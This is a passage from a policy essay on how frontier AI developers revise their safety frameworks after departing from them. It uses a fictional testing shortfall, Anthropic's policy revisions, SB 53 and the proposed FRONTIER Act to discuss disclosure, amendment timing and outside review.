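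| Did it follow its own procedure? | Part of the duty to comply with the framework | The update must receive the required approvals |
| Would its reason hold without the departure? | It must give a reason for a material change, but the reason need not be good | The changelog must explain why the framework changed |
| Does the amendment loosen the framework? | Almost no limit | The framework must stay state of the art |
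| Does the justification admit the departure? | No express duty, but an omission may mislead | The developer must record the departure, but not necessarily publish it |

In California and New York, the questions about past conduct and procedure are based on legal duties, while the others mostly call for judgements about good practice. Critics should distinguish the two, because a company can fall short of good practice without breaking the law.

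The fictional developer can no longer change two of its answers. It had known about the shortfall for a week when it adopted the amendment, and the six-day test would arguably have satisfied the new text. But it can still decline to apply the amendment to the 1 March release, show that the right people approved it, produce evidence that the ten-day rule was a mistake, and admit the departure. If it does all four, it will have honestly adopted a poor rule in "of suitable length", but if it does none of them, the amendment looks like evasion.

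Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does fairly well by these standards. It loosened the policy considerably, but Anthropic published it with a long explanation and before any known departure from the earlier version. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance, which he thought much better than "silently changing the RSP right before a release". He still argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and should lose trust for it. Both judgements can be right, because a company can be honest about abandoning a promise it should never have made.

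Version 2.2 of the same policy, which narrowed a security requirement eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out, is more doubtful. Whether it was an honest revision depends on whether Anthropic would have excluded sophisticated insiders from the requirement that month without a model waiting to be released. If OpenAI misread its own rule, its note on GPT-5.3-Codex fails the procedural test, because it loosened the rule without going through the amendment process.

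### Three hard cases

Suppose the fictional framework had required the outside experts to spend all ten days on a named set of hacking exercises. On the sixth day, they discover that the solutions were in the model's training data, so the remaining four days of testing would measure nothing. The developer stops the test, releases the model and later amends the rule.

The rule was mistaken, and the reason for changing it has nothing to do with excusing the release. Mistakes like this are to be expected. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, wrote that it was "extremely hard" to specify sensible thresholds years in advance. But the developer departed from its framework, because it could have changed the exercises before the release and didn't. The departure probably deserves a small penalty or none, provided the testers could examine the model properly in some other way.

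The amendment should also correct only the mistake. The developer can replace the leaked exercises, but it shouldn't use one faulty test as an excuse to abolish the ten-day period, which is a separate requirement.

In another version of the case, the developer had already planned to loosen the rule before the breach. In January, its staff circulated a draft that cut the testing period to six days and gave good reasons. The testing team followed the draft by mistake in February, and the developer adopted it on 15 March. The January draft is strong evidence of an honest motive, but it doesn't affect liability, because a draft doesn't bind anyone and the team should have followed the rule in force.

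Thomas wrote that Anthropic's staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, more than a year before the company published it. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic wrote the new policy in reaction to a single event, but it also means that outsiders spent a year relying on a policy the company was considering replacing. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas replied that there had been no single moment of decision, which is believable, since policies often change gradually. A company can't announce every idea its staff discuss, but once it has a serious draft that would remove a central promise, it should stop citing that promise to reassure people.

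The most difficult case is an amendment adopted the day before a release. Suppose the fictional developer notices on Friday 26 February that it will be four days short, its board committee approves a six-day rule on Sunday, and the model comes out on Monday as planned. If amendments bind from adoption, the developer has not departed from its framework under California law and has nothing to cure. In the European Union, the amendment may have come too late.

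Yet this developer, much like the original one, saw that it was about to break its rule and changed the rule to avoid doing so. Keeping to the old rule would have caused only a short delay. It could have continued testing from Monday to Thursday and released the model on Friday 5 March. A developer that rewrites a safety rule to avoid a four-day delay is evading the rule, even if lawfully, unless it has a very good reason and publishes that reason before the release.

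### Whether strictness makes frameworks vaguer

If breaking a definite rule can lead to a penalty that a later amendment can't remove, developers could respond by promising less. A cautious lawyer would advise against definite rules, and may also advise keeping a bad rule because changing it would draw attention to earlier breaches.

SB 53 allows frameworks to be very vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that nothing in the law stops a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This is a slight exaggeration, because a framework must address ten subjects, but a developer could address them all very briefly. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* makes the related criticism that the law requires companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works.

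There is also some evidence that criticism makes companies less willing to make commitments. According to the blogger thezvi, Holden Karnofsky treated the anger over Anthropic's abandoned commitments as a further reason to avoid hard ones. Thezvi replied that without the threat of anger, the commitments would have been worth nothing. That is true, but a company can still avoid the anger by never making the commitment.

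The worry about bad rules is easier to answer because liability for past conduct leaves a developer free to revise its framework for the future. The fictional developer may owe a penalty for testing too briefly before 1 March, but it owes nothing for deciding on 15 March that ten days was the wrong number. Keeping a bad rule is riskier than changing it, since the developer could break it again with every later release. The publicity problem remains, but regulators can reduce it by not treating a well-reasoned amendment as an admission of a breach.

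This answer does much less about vagueness. A developer that expects to be held to its framework still has a reason to write commitments that require very little, and a stronger reason if it has just paid a penalty. Enforcing frameworks at all creates this incentive. If amendments could cure breaches, developers might write more definite rules, but only because they could delete those rules after breaking them, so the problem would remain.

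Vaguer frameworks would be a serious loss. When Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds, Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Under a ten-day rule, trying to release the model on the sixth day sets off an alarm, but no release date does if the rule only requires a "suitable length".

Still, Stanford Law School suggests that a penalty of up to $1 million may be trivial to companies of this size. If so, it does little to deter breaches, but it also gives companies little reason to draft vague frameworks. They probably worry more about bad publicity, which a framework with no definite promises can also attract.

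Better drafting can remove much of the conflict. A specific rule with a specific exception is far more useful than a vague rule that could excuse any conduct. Suppose the fictional framework had required ten working days but let the board safety committee approve a shorter period in writing, provided that the developer published the committee's reasons before the release. The developer could then have released the model after six days without breaching the framework, and outsiders could still have checked whether it followed the rule.

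Lawmakers can also limit vagueness by specifying what a framework must contain. For example, a California Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require capability thresholds. But the developer still chooses the thresholds, so the requirement guarantees only that the framework will address them.

### Correcting a departure openly

The fictional developer noticed its mistake on 8 March and had a new rule a week later. If it wanted to correct the departure openly, it would leave the rule until near the end:

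1. Preserve the old text. The developer saves the framework that was in force on 1 March, along with the testing schedule and the approval records, and keeps the old version online. SB 53 requires it to retain only the information it redacted. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. The California Legislature wanted developers to keep their safety protocols, with the dates of any revisions, until five years after a model was last available.
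2. Record the departure. Someone writes down what the rule required, what the team did, and who noticed the difference and when. They do this before anyone argues about whether the rule was sensible.
3. Restore the missing safeguard or suspend the release. The testers complete the remaining four days, from 9 to 12 March. If those days might reveal a serious danger, the developer withdraws the model until they are over.
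4. Correct earlier statements. If the transparency report gave the wrong number of days, the developer fixes it and marks the correction. It also corrects anything it told customers or the AI Office.
5. Decide separately whether the rule should change. People who didn't work on the release consider this at a different meeting, with the results of the extra testing in front of them. They may well decide to keep the rule.
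6. Publish and notify. The developer publishes its account of the departure together with any amendment, before it relies on the new text. It gives the AI Office access to the amended framework. Neither state requires a notice about the departure itself, so writing to the Attorney General would be voluntary.

In an emergency, the developer should withdraw the model first and write the record afterwards. In other cases the order is useful because a company that amends its framework first may come to see the other steps as unnecessary. Once the rule requires only "suitable" testing, it is hard to persuade busy people to complete four more days of testing under the old rule.

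Suspension doesn't work once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, because it can't get them back. Completing the tests at that point would show how dangerous the release was without making it safer. Developers who plan to release weights have more reason to check compliance beforehand.

The developer's lawyers may object to putting any of this in writing because the record would be evidence of a breach, but the Attorney General could prove the breach without it. Being candid may also get the developer some leniency, although SB 53 doesn't guarantee any.

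### Two ways to justify the same amendment

The fictional developer could justify its new rule like this:

> We have updated our requirements for outside testing. A fixed testing period does not suit every model, and the new wording lets evaluators match the length of testing to the model. We remain committed to rigorous independent testing.

Most of this could be true, but it looks like an ordinary policy update, so a reader wouldn't know that the developer had departed from its framework. The word "remain" is the riskiest part because it implies that the developer had been following its testing rule until now, which could make the justification a misleading statement under SB 53.

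If the developer had corrected the departure openly and still wanted the same rule, it could write this instead:

> On 1 March 2027 we released a model after six working days of outside testing. Our framework required ten, so the release did not comply with it. We noticed the mistake on 8 March. The testers completed the remaining four days on 12 March and found no new risks. We have also decided to replace the ten-day rule with a requirement for testing "of suitable length", because a single fixed period does not suit every model. The change applies only to future releases. We will publish the planned length before each round of testing begins. The previous version of the framework is still available on this page.

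The disclosure takes only a few sentences, and it changes how readers see the reason for the amendment. A single period may not suit every model, but the first paragraph gives no evidence that ten days was too long for this one. A developer that had to publish the two paragraphs together might realise that it needed a better reason or should keep the ten-day period.

The promise to publish the planned length is an improvement because it gives outsiders a number to check. But the developer should put it in the framework itself, because the duty to comply with the framework probably doesn't cover a promise that appears only in the justification.

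### What OpenAI and Congress have proposed

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's call for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". None of these requests addressed how developers may revise their frameworks.

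In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, restated the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that a developer should promptly notify an organisation when one of the developer's models breaks through the organisation's security and gains access to protected systems or information. This is the closest OpenAI came to asking for a duty to disclose departures, but it would not cover the fictional case, in which nobody broke into anything. Lehane also acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and backed two California bills on independent assessors and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Outside assessors could help detect departures, though OpenAI did not present the bills as a way to police amendments.

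In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, deals with framework changes most directly. It is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). The bill would fill one of SB 53's gaps by defining a material modification as a "significant change" to a framework, including to how the developer assesses or reduces catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. The official would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers could no longer loosen their frameworks below them.

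The bill, however, keeps California's 30-day period for publishing a justification, and its framework provisions don't specify whether a change can excuse an earlier departure from the framework. By contrast, if the official changes the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, the change applies only to "obligations arising on or after its effective date". Congress could settle the question for federal law by copying that phrase into the rule on framework amendments.

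The bill could also make a quick amendment more tempting, because it counts each day of a continuing violation separately, at up to $1 million a day. If a court treated the fictional breach as continuing, the developer could owe up to $14 million for 1 to 14 March. The developer would then argue that its amendment ended the violation on 15 March, and by that argument, amending sooner would have lowered the maximum penalty. Lawmakers who want daily penalties should specify that such a violation ends when the developer restores the missing safeguard, not when it rewrites the rule.

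The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill was aimed at. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws. It describes no provision on framework amendments in any of the bills.

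The other two bills would make a developer's own framework less important. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), would require models to meet government safety standards, which a developer couldn't amend after a breach. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, so even if it passed soon, developers would keep writing most of their own rules for some time.

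### Closing the gap

The simplest reform is to require each release to comply with the version of the framework that is public that day, whatever the developer has approved in private. This would end the dispute over adoption and publication dates and make a false adoption date useless. It would add almost no work for developers, who can publish a document in minutes. But it wouldn't stop a developer from publishing a looser rule on the morning of a release.

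Lawmakers could deal with that by requiring a developer to publish any loosening of its framework two weeks before relying on it, while letting it tighten the framework immediately. A workable standard for loosening is whether the new text would allow any release that the old text would have forbidden. An amendment that shortened the safety tests and doubled the number of testers would rightly need notice, because it would allow a release after shorter tests than the old text required.

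Rules that turn out to be dangerous should be an exception. If a framework requires a developer to give outside testers access through a system that hackers have just broken into, the developer shouldn't have to keep the connection open for two weeks. It could suspend the rule at once, publish the suspension with as much explanation as security allows, and delay any affected release until it has a replacement rule.

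The public would not learn of a past departure from either of these reforms, so a duty to disclose departures is probably the most valuable addition. The SEC's rule on codes of ethics shows that a short deadline is practical. The July FRONTIER Act would instead use a yearly outside audit, which is slower. The auditor would describe and explain any material deviations from the framework, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

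That would be a large improvement on SB 53, but the bill doesn't specify which version the auditor should use if the framework changed during the year. An auditor who arrived at the fictional developer in December 2027 would find a framework that required testing "of suitable length", and might conclude that six days in February had been enough. The bill should require auditors to measure conduct against the text in force when it occurred.

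A disclosure duty also depends on someone noticing the departure and being willing to report it. Lawmakers could encourage developers to report their own departures by setting a lower maximum penalty for those reported promptly. Employees need a safe way to report departures that developers don't disclose. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July bill because it gave whistleblowers no route for reporting violations.

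Outside review of amendments would be the strongest safeguard and the hardest to set up. Under the July bill, the very largest developers would have to hire licensed organisations to assess whether their frameworks were adequate and report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. A reviewer would probably object to the wording "of suitable length", but perhaps only after the developer had released several models under it. To prevent that, the reviewer would have to approve any amendment that loosened the framework before it took effect.

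Prior approval could be slow, and reviewers may hesitate to offend the companies that pay them. The bill's audit provisions partly address the second problem, because they forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbid payments that depend on the result. Smaller companies might also struggle. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, raised this concern about OpenAI's requests to California. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he says that new policies and the committees to review them "slow down development". Limiting prior approval to the largest developers and to amendments that loosen a framework would address most of this concern.

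Some of the necessary reviewers may soon be in place. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A developer could ask its auditor to review a proposal to loosen its framework without waiting for Congress.

In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups went further, asking Congress to let the government set binding safety standards. The groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow "even their own commitments". If the government set a minimum period for outside testing, a developer could not escape it by amending its framework. But if that minimum were five days, a developer that had promised ten could still break its promise and then try to rewrite it.
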